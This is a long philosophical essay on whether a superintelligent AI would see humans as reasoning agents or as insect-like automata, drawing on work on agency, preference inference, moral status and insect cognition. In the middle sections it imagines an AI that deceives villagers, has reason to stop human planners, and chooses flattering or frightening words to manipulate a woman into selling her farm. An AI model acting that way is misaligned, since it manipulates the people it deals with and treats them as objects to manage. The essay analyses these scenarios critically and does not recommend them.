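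The boundary between a thing and its surroundings can vary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person using a stick may or may not count it as part of themselves, depending on what they are doing with it. The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball does not. But an observer who included a person's genes, upbringing and exposure to advertising might trace a purchase to these and not to the buyer. Goals are even easier to attribute. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.

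Adaptation matters most for the comparison with insects. If a system follows a rule that gives one action for each input, an observer who counts every change of action as adaptation will say that it adapts, while one who counts only changes in the rule will say that it never does. An observer could treat a whole human life as one fixed rule that takes everything a person has experienced and gives the next action. By that description, no human has ever adapted to anything, however much they learned. The same description applies to the superintelligence, so it would not have adapted either. A description that makes everything rigid is of little use for deciding which creatures are more rigid than others.

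Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They also leave open how to choose a frame, although they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be the standard. This is the argument's most important gap, because even if an observer must choose a frame, some choices may be better than others.

### Wants and mistakes

An observer that has decided to treat people as agents must still work out what they want, and human irrationality makes this hard. A chess player who loses may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what an irrational agent wants.

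A person can be described by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the observed behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any *R*, some planner makes this equation true. This holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching cannot reveal which *R* is correct.

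Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. In a third, the person is perfectly irrational and always wants the exact opposite of what they are doing. An observer who has a program that reproduces the behaviour can turn it into any of these with very little extra code. A sensible explanation has to add information about which actions were mistakes, so it is probably longer. Favouring explanations that run faster does not help, because the fixed routine takes no longer to run than the program for the behaviour.

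The fixed-routine explanation is the purest form of the insect view, and a preference for simplicity would not lead a superintelligence to reject it. However, the theorem does not require the routine to be as simple as the goose's egg retrieval. The shortest program that reproduced everything a person would do would have to cover their replies to every argument and their plans for every emergency. It would quite possibly contain something that represented goals and searched for ways to reach them, like the planner in the woman's trip to the station. The result therefore casts more doubt on whether an observer could discover exactly what we want than on whether it could discover that we reason.

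People can judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions. We cannot have learned these purely by observation. These assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle and sometimes changed their minds.

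A superintelligence could read what people have written about their wants and regrets, but writing is behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The system would have to assume that when someone writes "I shouldn't have sold the house", this is at least some evidence of a mistake. That assumption is modest, and any observer would need something like it to learn from human books.

### Whether some frames are better

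One objection is that frame-dependence makes thinking or agency a fact about the observer. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) raise it against Abel and colleagues in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, arguing that agency could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. But frame-dependence does not always have this effect. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but whether it hits another car does not. Similarly, two observers may describe the triangle's detour differently, but whether it goes round a wall does not depend on the observer.

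Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a more realist version of Dennett's approach. He argues that if treating a system as an agent explains it well, that is evidence that it really is one, especially if nothing else explains it well. List compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On this account, an observer that never needed to think about our goals would merely lack one kind of evidence that we have them.

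*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two. It proves that whenever a system can keep something within set limits, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. The beliefs depend partly on the observer, so another observer might attribute different ones, but the regularities that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. The theorem covers very simple machines because it allows the beliefs to be trivial. It therefore fits Dennett's view that thermostats and people differ in degree.

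Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and there is no end to such distinctions. With other agents involved, the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. If one mouse sees another move away from the cheese, it has to reason about the other's reasoning to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

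These are good reasons to doubt that any observer could state a person's goals exactly, but weaker reasons to doubt that the person has any. An observer who can't tell which cheese a mouse prefers can still distinguish the mouse from a stone by moving the cheese, because only the mouse will follow it.

### Looking inside

Besides behaviour, an observer could use the reasoning behind an action as evidence of what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. Her action is the same either way, but an observer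 who could follow her reasoning might be able to tell whether she wanted to win the money or flatter Bob. The observer would still have to know which states of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

Kagan and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to change how it processes information as a result of its own activity. They present this internal requirement as necessary for agency but not sufficient. A simple thermostat fails it because it responds only to its present input. Some electrical components also respond to past inputs, but they fail it because the way they respond never changes. Networks of biological neurons meet the requirement, so it would not separate humans from insects. An adaptive electrical component that Kagan and colleagues simulate also meets it. Whether a system meets the requirement still depends on how the observer describes it.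 If the observer counts the changing rule as part of the system's state, the system follows one fixed rule, which determines how that state changes.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural and internal evidence. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a goal in grids of different sizes, one step at a time. It did worse in grids that were larger or had more walls, but turning or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout. It could also fetch a key to open a door, but when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This looks rather like a response to a trigger, although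 the model otherwise pursued its goal well.

They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were rough, usually placing the model and the goal close to their true positions but often missing walls. Even so, they helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. An observer who saw only the behaviour might have counted these moves as evidence against a goal, when the model may have been pursuing its goal with mistaken beliefs. A superintelligence could also consider people's beliefs when interpreting their behaviour. A man who walks away from the station may still be trying to catch a train if he believes that the station is in that direction.

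With only four possible moves, some matches would occur by chance, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Across all moves, the decoded maps also fitted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grids did. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes a match easier. When they altered the model's internal activity to move the goal or the model's own position, its choices changed only if they altered all the layers at once. They have therefore not shown that the decoded maps guide the model.

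The probe also reflects the observer's choices, since Arghal and colleagues trained it to look for walls, open cells, the goal and the model itself. Similarly, a superintelligence examining human brains would find beliefs about stations only if it looked for something like them. But the observer does not control whether the search succeeds. A probe trained to find a map in a system with no information about its surroundings would do no better than guessing on new grids.

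## The view that it would see that we think and need not value it

A superintelligence could recognise that humans act on reasons and still give that fact no weight when deciding what to do. People already do this to one another. A con artist, for example, has to work out what his victim hopes for, whom she trusts and which stories would make her suspicious. He has to treat her as a thinking being to predict what she will do, but this doesn't stop him from taking her savings.

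Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known critics of efforts to build superintelligent AI, expect something like this. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a machine good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators had meant. They worry that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". They therefore reject the idea of a machine that wipes out humanity by blindly carrying on with its task, like a runaway lawnmower.

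They are just as critical of stories in which machines hate us. In *The Matrix*, as they describe it, human illogic and emotion disgust the machines, but disgust is a human emotion. The same criticism applies to the idea that a superintelligence would despise us as insects, because contempt is also a human reaction.

### Intelligence and goals

The main support for this view is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. (A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and not as a step towards something else.) A standard model of rational choice shows why many people find the thesis plausible. In this model, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

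EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, U(*o*) is how much the agent wants that outcome, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. Learning more about people improves the agent's estimate of P, and more computing power lets it compare more actions, but neither changes U.

Suppose such a machine wants to build a power station in a valley with a village in it. If it models the villagers as thinking beings, it will expect them to hire a lawyer, call the newspapers and perhaps damage the equipment. It may then buy them out, deceive them or build somewhere else, precautions it would not take with an anthill. So recognising that we think could change how a superintelligence treated us even if it cared nothing for us. The change would not always favour us, because a machine that knows we can plan has a reason to stop us.

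In humans, understanding and sympathy often come together. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are alike. Some sympathy may come with that method. A machine might predict people in a different way, without the sympathy.

Deep Blue is their example of an ability without the usual feelings. After a game in 1996, Kasparov wrote that it had made "a wonderful and extremely human move", a pawn sacrifice he had thought no computer would make. The program found the move by searching, and it had no love of chess or desire to prove itself. Chess is much simpler than people, so this is weak evidence about how a machine would come to understand us. The con artist is perhaps better evidence, since he has a human brain and still understands his victims without caring about them.

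The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't make indifference likely. A mind far more intelligent than ours could also want our happiness above all else. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that training will give AI systems strange goals nobody asked for. Evidence for or against that premise has to come from real systems, including the attitudes of current models towards people.

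### Whether it would find us fascinating

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the hope that a superintelligence would keep us because we are interesting, much as people protect rare birds. They think it could learn about the world and test hypotheses without anything like curiosity, just as chess programs win without dedication. If it did value interesting things, it could probably find more interesting uses for our matter and energy, such as building other minds to study. And if it found humans, or something like them, the most fascinating things possible, they expect the result would be horrible for us. A wish to preserve history might be no better, since the machine could satisfy it by keeping our brains in amber or storing a digital record of where our atoms used to be.

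The point about better uses for our matter applies best to a machine that wants to make every atom as interesting as possible. One that wanted a varied collection might keep us. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine able to collect all of that light would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. But it would still have to be willing to give up that small amount. Fascination with us would not guarantee our survival either, since Victorian naturalists who loved beetles killed them and pinned them in drawers.

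### Whether understanding a thinker gives a reason to respect it

The philosopher Tim Mulgan, who wrote the Oxford University Press essay on what superintelligences might value, traces the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Followers of Hume hold that desires are beyond rational criticism, so learning more about the world may show you how to get what you want but shouldn't change what you want. Kantians, in Mulgan's account, reply that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. The orthogonality thesis fits better with Hume's view.

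Kant's own argument is more about what reason requires of rational beings than about which desires they end up with. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that every rational being exists as an end in itself, and that nobody may use such a being merely as a means. He meant this to hold for all rational beings, not only humans, so it would forbid a superintelligence to use us merely as a means.

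Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. An agent that chooses a goal for a reason takes the goal to be worth pursuing. Most goals have no value on their own, so their value comes from being chosen by a reasoning agent. The agent must therefore value its own ability to choose. Humans have the same ability, so a superintelligence that valued its own ability but not ours would be inconsistent.

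The last step is the hardest to defend. A woman who values her own kidneys because she needs them can consistently care less about a stranger's. A superintelligence could likewise value its ability to choose because it helps achieve its goals, and accept that we value ours for the same reason, without valuing ours too. Korsgaard answers that reasons are not private in this way, so someone who really understands another person's reason already feels its force. But a general who captures the enemy's plans can understand every reason in them without wanting the enemy to succeed.

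A machine might also pursue its goals without judging them worth pursuing, in which case the argument would not apply. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that an indifferent superintelligence would be making a mistake, not that one is impossible.

Mulgan describes another way understanding might lead to shared values. Understanding the world helps an agent get whatever it wants, so superintelligences would look for knowledge far beyond ours. They might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and freely give up their original goals for it. Since they could reprogram themselves, they might change more thoroughly than any human convert. Mulgan thinks we can't rule this out until we understand the universe ourselves.

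A Humean would reply that a machine could learn of a cosmic purpose without being motivated by it. The machine might even guard against such motivation, because if its goals changed, it would stop pursuing its present ones. Mulgan's own warning that the correct values might not be friendly to humans, even if superintelligences converged on them, seems more serious. Superintelligences might come to believe in a God to whom we are irrelevant, and a machine designed to be friendly might then reluctantly disregard us. If its values were correct, its indifference to us would not be a mistake, so it matters whether a superior being could be right to rank us lower.

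### Nozick's superior beings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as people usually think we stand to animals and, if so, whether they would be justified in using us for their own benefit.

Nozick imagines a scale with three moral statuses. A being of the first status may not be sacrificed for anyone else. A being of the second may be sacrificed for beings higher on the scale, but not for its equals. A being of the third may be sacrificed for its equals as well as its superiors. People tend to assume that they have the first status and animals have the third. Nozick suggests that we might have the second. The first two statuses differ only in what beings above us may do to us, and we have never met such beings. Our belief that it is wrong to use a person for the benefit of other people would be true under either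 status.

In Nozick's story, the visitors pass through all our known stages of moral development in childhood and then fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us because we are too primitive. They claim that they may sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities, and that they came to see this only as they matured.

We would find it hard to judge this claim. A child may think her parents are cruel to take her for an injection, but they are right to do it, for reasons she can't follow. But Nozick remarks that later stages are not always better, since senility also comes only after the stages before it. Visitors who simply wanted our planet would also have a motive to tell us the same story.

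As Milburn explains in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (2017), Nozick also thought that people have rights because they can guide their lives by an overall conception that they choose to accept. He connected this ability with the meaning of life. We would still have it if superior beings arrived. If this ability is what makes it wrong to use us, it would seem to be wrong for those beings to use us too, unless some still higher ability exempted them.

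### Whether there is a status above personhood

Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that no moral status is higher than personhood. He is writing about technologies that would improve human minds, but his argument applies equally well to AI. For Buchanan, a person is roughly a being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account by them. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012), Agar describes the argument as treating personhood as a threshold, unlike wealth, which can always increase. People differ greatly in how well they reason, and we don't give the better reasoners a higher moral status. Buchanan thinks someone whose reasoning improved enormously would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being above persons. He also asks why, if there are higher statuses, nobody can describe what would qualify a being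 for one.

Human equality is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Agar borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a strong threshold changes status, while very large improvements above a weak one might, though moderate ones don't. Suppose we could score the ability to reason about action, that personhood begins at 10, and that people who reach that level score between 10 and 20. If the threshold is strong, a being that scores 1,000 has the same status as one that scores 12. If it is weak, there may be another threshold at 500. Both accounts give everyone between 10 and 20 the same status, so we can't learn which is right from our experience of one another.

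Douglas argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013) that Buchanan's response to the possibility of higher moral statuses fails. Agar goes further and argues that a higher status probably exists. He thinks we should expect to be unable to describe one. If a status depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. Similarly, someone who really understands Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete can reproduce its main steps.

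Agar then reasons from the cases we know. Rocks have no moral weight, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since abilities could improve far beyond the human level, he thinks there is probably a moral status above that of persons. He admits that three cases are a small base. Each step up also came with a new capacity, feeling in sheep and acting on reasons in persons, so the pattern gives little support to the idea that more of the same capacity would bring a higher status.

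The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009) accepts much of this criticism but still thinks a higher status is conceivable. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, he imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that merely strengthening our present capacities would not give supra-persons a higher status. But improvements can combine to produce something new, as self-consciousness presumably grew out of abilities our animal ancestors had. McMahan suggests that supra-persons might be able to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This might make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

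McMahan also explains what a higher status could amount to. Most people think that killing an innocent person is permissible in an extreme enough emergency, so our protection is very strong but not absolute. Suppose everyone agreed that it was permissible only when there was no other way to save about a thousand other innocent people from murder. He finds it plausible enough that saving 900 supra-persons might also justify killing one of us, or that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 of us. On these figures we would rank below supra-persons but far above insects.

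McMahan distrusts the idea that the only important line falls just below us, which he calls "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. He also spends much of his paper on a problem with ranking beings by their mental capacities. Most people believe that humans with very severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as everyone else, although some animals have comparable capacities. A superintelligence that ranked us below itself because our minds are more limited would have to explain why the same reasoning did not rank some humans below others. Anyone who is sure that limited mental capacities don't lower a human's status has a reason to doubt the superintelligence's ranking too.

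### What a higher status would permit

Agar is much more pessimistic than McMahan about how superior beings might rightly treat us. Besides emergencies, he considers what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing lower beings would greatly benefit higher ones. People perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Yet a monkey with Parkinson's disease would get an expensive new treatment only after every human patient had. Agar thinks beings above us might be entitled to use us in similar ways.

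Whether a superintelligence would have to value our ability to think depends on why it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent. One explanation is that people can reason about what to do, which would remain true after a superintelligence arrived. Another is that people have the highest status of anyone involved, which might no longer be true. Agar prefers the second explanation because, in the cases we know, it is acceptable for higher beings to use lower ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or test drugs on monkeys.

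The first explanation seems better. A doctor asks for a patient's consent because the patient has a view about what should happen to him. It would be odd if she could stop asking once astronomers had found a cleverer being in another galaxy. Agar's examples of carrots and monkeys also leave the matter open, since neither had a right to refuse before superior beings appeared.

Agar also argues that we might be wrong about our status because we should defer to minds better than ours. He accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so, although it still seems absurd to him. But he recommends deferring only to superior beings who are sincere. We trust mathematicians partly because they want to get the answer right and can check one another's work. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, a superintelligence could be excellent at reasoning about morality and have no interest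 in telling us what it found.

### Equal status and unequal interests

Some philosophers deny that moral status comes in degrees. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* contrasts this unitarian view, which Peter Singer holds, with Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view. For Singer, a given amount of welfare matters equally whoever has it, while Kagan gives it more weight when it belongs to a being of higher status. David DeGrazia has tentatively defended a unitarian model. As Douglas describes it in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (2012), all sentient beings have the same status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. For example, we should normally save a human before a dog because of the human's interests, not because humans have higher status.

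Equal status might protect us less than it seems to. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human. If we added up pleasure, this AI's could outweigh the greatest pleasures of all eight billion people combined more than a hundred times over, even if its status were no higher than theirs. Nozick had used a similar case, the "utility monster", to argue that adding up welfare this way must be wrong.

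Schwitzgebel also imagines an AI capable of achievements and relationships as far beyond us as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle. He asks, without answering, whether we should yield to such systems and let rescuers save them first in an emergency, or regard ourselves as their equals because we have already crossed the last threshold.

A superintelligence without experiences would have no welfare to add up, and on a view like DeGrazia's it would have no moral status either. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI without consciousness falls far short of being a person. He notes that if an AI had vast powers of conscious reasoning but no feelings, it would be our superior on some theories, our equal on others and not a person at all on others. So a superintelligence that ranked itself above us would need evidence of its own intelligence, and would also need to know whether it was conscious and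 which theory of moral status was correct.

### Participants and things to manage

Even a superintelligence that never thought about moral status would have to deal with people in some way. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take to another person. In one, we treat the person as a participant in a relationship and respond to the goodwill or ill will in what they do. If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of spite, but you will resent only the spiteful act. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings belong to the same attitude.

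When we take what Strawson called the objective attitude, we see another person as someone to manage, cure or train. We may talk to them and even negotiate with them, but we don't really reason with them. People take this attitude towards someone with a severe delusion, but they can also take it towards capable people, out of curiosity, as a matter of policy or for a rest from the strain of involvement.

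One can therefore take the objective attitude towards someone without doubting that they think. A diplomat can plan how to handle a foreign minister while knowing that the minister is cleverer than he is. A superintelligence could take Dennett's intentional stance towards us, predicting everything we do from our beliefs and desires, and still see us only as things to manage.

Being able to predict us might well lead a superintelligent AI not to value our thinking. Suppose it wants a woman to sell her farm, and can work out what she would do after hearing each of a thousand sentences. Some give her good reasons to sell, while others flatter or frighten her. A human buyer has to offer reasons and wait to see what she makes of them. The AI can pick whichever sentence works best, and whether it contains a good reason matters only if that affects the result.

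But prediction alone does not justify the objective attitude. We can be almost certain that an honest friend will return the money she borrowed, and we trust her more for it. A surgeon who is sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because asking is not just a way of finding out the answer. Strawson similarly thought that we should not take the objective attitude towards everyone even if all human behaviour had prior causes, because we take it for other reasons, such as a person's incapacity or our own purposes. By that reasoning, a superintelligence would be wrong to infer from its successful predictions that we were incapable of reasoning with it.

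Strawson also thought that humans could not give up the participant attitude entirely, because our commitment to ordinary relationships goes too deep. A superintelligence might have no such commitment. It might take the objective attitude before making any predictions about us, because it had never felt resentment or gratitude towards anyone. Beings who can't foresee what others will do often have to ask them. A superintelligence's predictions would remove that need, and with it one practical reason for learning to treat us differently.

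People could sometimes tell which attitude the machine was taking by whether its methods would still work if it disclosed them. The woman would probably keep the farm if she learned that the machine had chosen its words to frighten her into selling, whereas she could still find a good reason to sell convincing even if she knew exactly why the machine had given it.

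## How rigid insect behaviour is, and how rigid human behaviour is

Comparing humans to insects assumes that insects are automata and that people are not. A superintelligent AI's decision to class us with insects would matter less if insects are more flexible than that, and the AI would have better grounds for it if people are more rigid than they think. Biologists and psychologists have tested both assumptions and found that neither is completely true.

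### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known evidence that insects are automata is a story about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance as food for her young. She leaves it there, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the popular version, she does this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in.

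Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she did the same thing each time. The other wasps he tried in her colony were just as persistent. But at a second colony some distance away, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae after two or three rounds and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, at a third site, moving the cricket made the wasps repeat their routine every time.

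Fabre decided, without giving a reason, that the persistent wasps were normal and the others were exceptions. He rejected evolution and believed that God had created each species with its behaviour. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, who accepted Darwin's theory and expected animals to vary, repeated the test on a related wasp that hunts grasshoppers. The wasp went through her routine four times, and the fifth time she dragged the grasshopper in without stopping. The next day she again went through four rounds before doing this, and on the last day of the experiment seven. So she could break the routine, but she doesn't seem to have remembered the change from one day to the next.

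A popular biology book of 1931, by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, gave both results in one paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, probably took the story from there for *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). He left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, and without the name the story was hard to check. Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's version in 1982, Dennett used it on and off for thirty years, and many philosophers and computer scientists repeated it as established fact.

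Biologists had meanwhile kept running the test. In the late 1930s Gerard Baerends worked with a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, and could make it repeat its visit to the burrow up to twenty times. In 1959 Walter Teschner got only three or four repeats from another species. He also noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, going in head first and coming out facing their prey. To skip the visit, they would first have to learn to turn round outside.

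The most thorough version of Fabre's experiment is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as fifteen different spots between 2 and 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated their visit to the burrow all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Someone who tested only one of these wasps would have had about a 39 per cent chance of seeing roughly what Fabre saw. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

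Some of these wasps are therefore quite rigid in this one routine. But Baerends's wasps could look after several nests at once. He swapped the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that a wasp inspects each larva and its food supply, and that what she finds affects how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and the next. Teschner watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep sandy slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away. She failed six times to grab it in time. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned round, and pulled it in.

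### Why people kept telling the story

Keijzer suggests that the wasp story succeeded partly because it suits people who disagree about the mind. Fabre could use it to argue that insects have only instinct and that human reason is therefore special, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to argue that a mechanism can produce behaviour that looks intelligent, and so might produce human intelligence too. Neither side had much reason to look for the wasps that did not behave as the story describes.

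The other explanation is about perception. People automatically see some moving things as agents and others as objects. Keijzer cites a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which displays that normally looked alive stopped looking alive once viewers could control them. Readers of the wasp story would likewise stop seeing the wasp as an agent once the experimenter can make her start again whenever he likes. Keijzer presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

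If he is right, the finding is worrying for anyone who expects a powerful AI to judge us fairly. A superintelligence that could reliably get people to do what it wanted would be in the position of the man moving the cricket. If it had the same tendency as Barrett and Johnson's viewers, we would look less like agents to it as its control over us grew, even though we had not changed. The only particular reason to think it would have that tendency is that it might pick it up from human writing, where it would also find the wrong version of the wasp story much more often than the right one.

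### What bees can learn

Researchers have since given bumblebees many problems that no wild bee faces. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016), Alem, Perry and colleagues attached a string to an artificial flower full of sugar water and put the flower under a small transparent table, with the string sticking out. None of 291 bees got the flower out in their first five minutes. Most tried to reach it through the tabletop. Of the 110 that had a second try, two succeeded, partly by accidentally moving the string.

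Training worked much better. The researchers taught 23 of 40 bees to pull the string by placing the flower a little further under the table at each stage, which took about five hours per bee. Another 25 bees watched a trained bee pull the string ten times, and 15 of them then pulled it themselves. None of 15 other bees learned from watching the flower slide out with no bee pulling it.

The bees had clearly learned something they were not born knowing, but it is less clear that they understood what the string was for. When Alem and colleagues coiled the string so that the first tugs didn't bring the flower closer, bees that had watched a demonstrator did not solve the task. The researchers concluded that association and trial and error were enough to explain the results. As Giurfa (2012) argued in *Social Learning in Insects*, the important question is how insects achieve their feats, not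 whether they do.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings...*, tested the bees' understanding more directly by offering them one string attached to a flower and another with a gap in it. Of 21 bees that had never pulled a string, ten chose the attached one first, about as many as guessing would produce. After training with straight strings, 17 of 18 chose correctly in one version of the test. But when the attached string was coiled, only 11 of 20 did, and bees that could not see the string joined to the flower during training did no better than chance on their first choice. Wen and colleagues think the trained bees were looking for a remembered shape, like a lollipop, and did not understand that a gap makes a string useless.

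Bees show no preference for the attached string when they can't see the food getting closer, which is a good reason to doubt that they plan when they pull strings. But this is a poor way to separate insects from animals that think, because New Caledonian crows, which are famous for making tools, show no preference under the same conditions. People rely on remembered associations too, for example when they restart a router because that worked last time.

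Bees do not always copy exactly what they see. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017), bees got sugar for moving a small ball to a target. Observer bees watched demonstrators move a ball over a long distance, but then mostly used whichever ball was nearest the target, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved. This saved effort, and a creature that could only imitate would not have done it. Another possible explanation is that the observers headed for the target and used the first ball they met. The movement itself was probably not new to them, since bee researcher Dave Goulson points out in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal, then do it better* that bumblebees already drag nesting material while walking backwards.

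### Learning what no bee worked out alone

Some scientists have argued that only humans can learn from others what they could never have discovered alone. Nobody could work out how to split the atom in one lifetime, but a student can learn it in a few years. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) tested whether bees can do this on a small scale.

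Researchers built a box with sugar water under a rotating lid. To turn the lid, a bee had to push a red tab, but a blue tab blocked it, and pushing the blue tab gave no reward. Some bees had opened an earlier one-step box without help (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*). Three colonies had three hours a day to try the new box, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened it. Even the bees being trained to demonstrate the solution would not push the blue tab until the researchers temporarily put sugar under it as well.

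Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to about 13 hours. Five learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for the first step, and two of these opened ten or more boxes.

The result shows that a bee can acquire a skill that a whole colony failed to discover in 72 hours. It is unclear whether the bees understood that one step made the next possible. All five successes came from the ten bees whose demonstrators squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, while none of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned anything useful. The successful bees may therefore have learned one long movement rather than a two-step plan. Trained demonstrators also often pushed the blocked red tab first and then went back to the blue one, so they had not entirely lost the habit of heading straight for the sugar.

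### A box and a banana for bees

In a June 2026 *Science* paper, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues made the most ambitious claim about insect thinking so far. They adapted for bees Wolfgang Köhler's experiments of more than a century ago, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana.

Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* describes an arena about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 high, too low for a bee to fly in. The bees first learned that a blue flower on the floor held sugar. Next, a foam ball covered the flower, and they had to push the ball off. The researchers then moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. To reach it, a bee had to roll the ball into that pit and climb on top. According to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, 16 of 22 bees did this. Bees that had encountered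 only the flower beforehand, or neither the flower nor the ball, did worse.

These bees had never practised using a ball as a step, but they had practised moving one to get sugar, so the task was not completely new to them. Bumblebees also roll balls for no reward, apparently for fun. Loukola acknowledges in Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026) that the bees in this first experiment might have been playing and solved the problem by chance.

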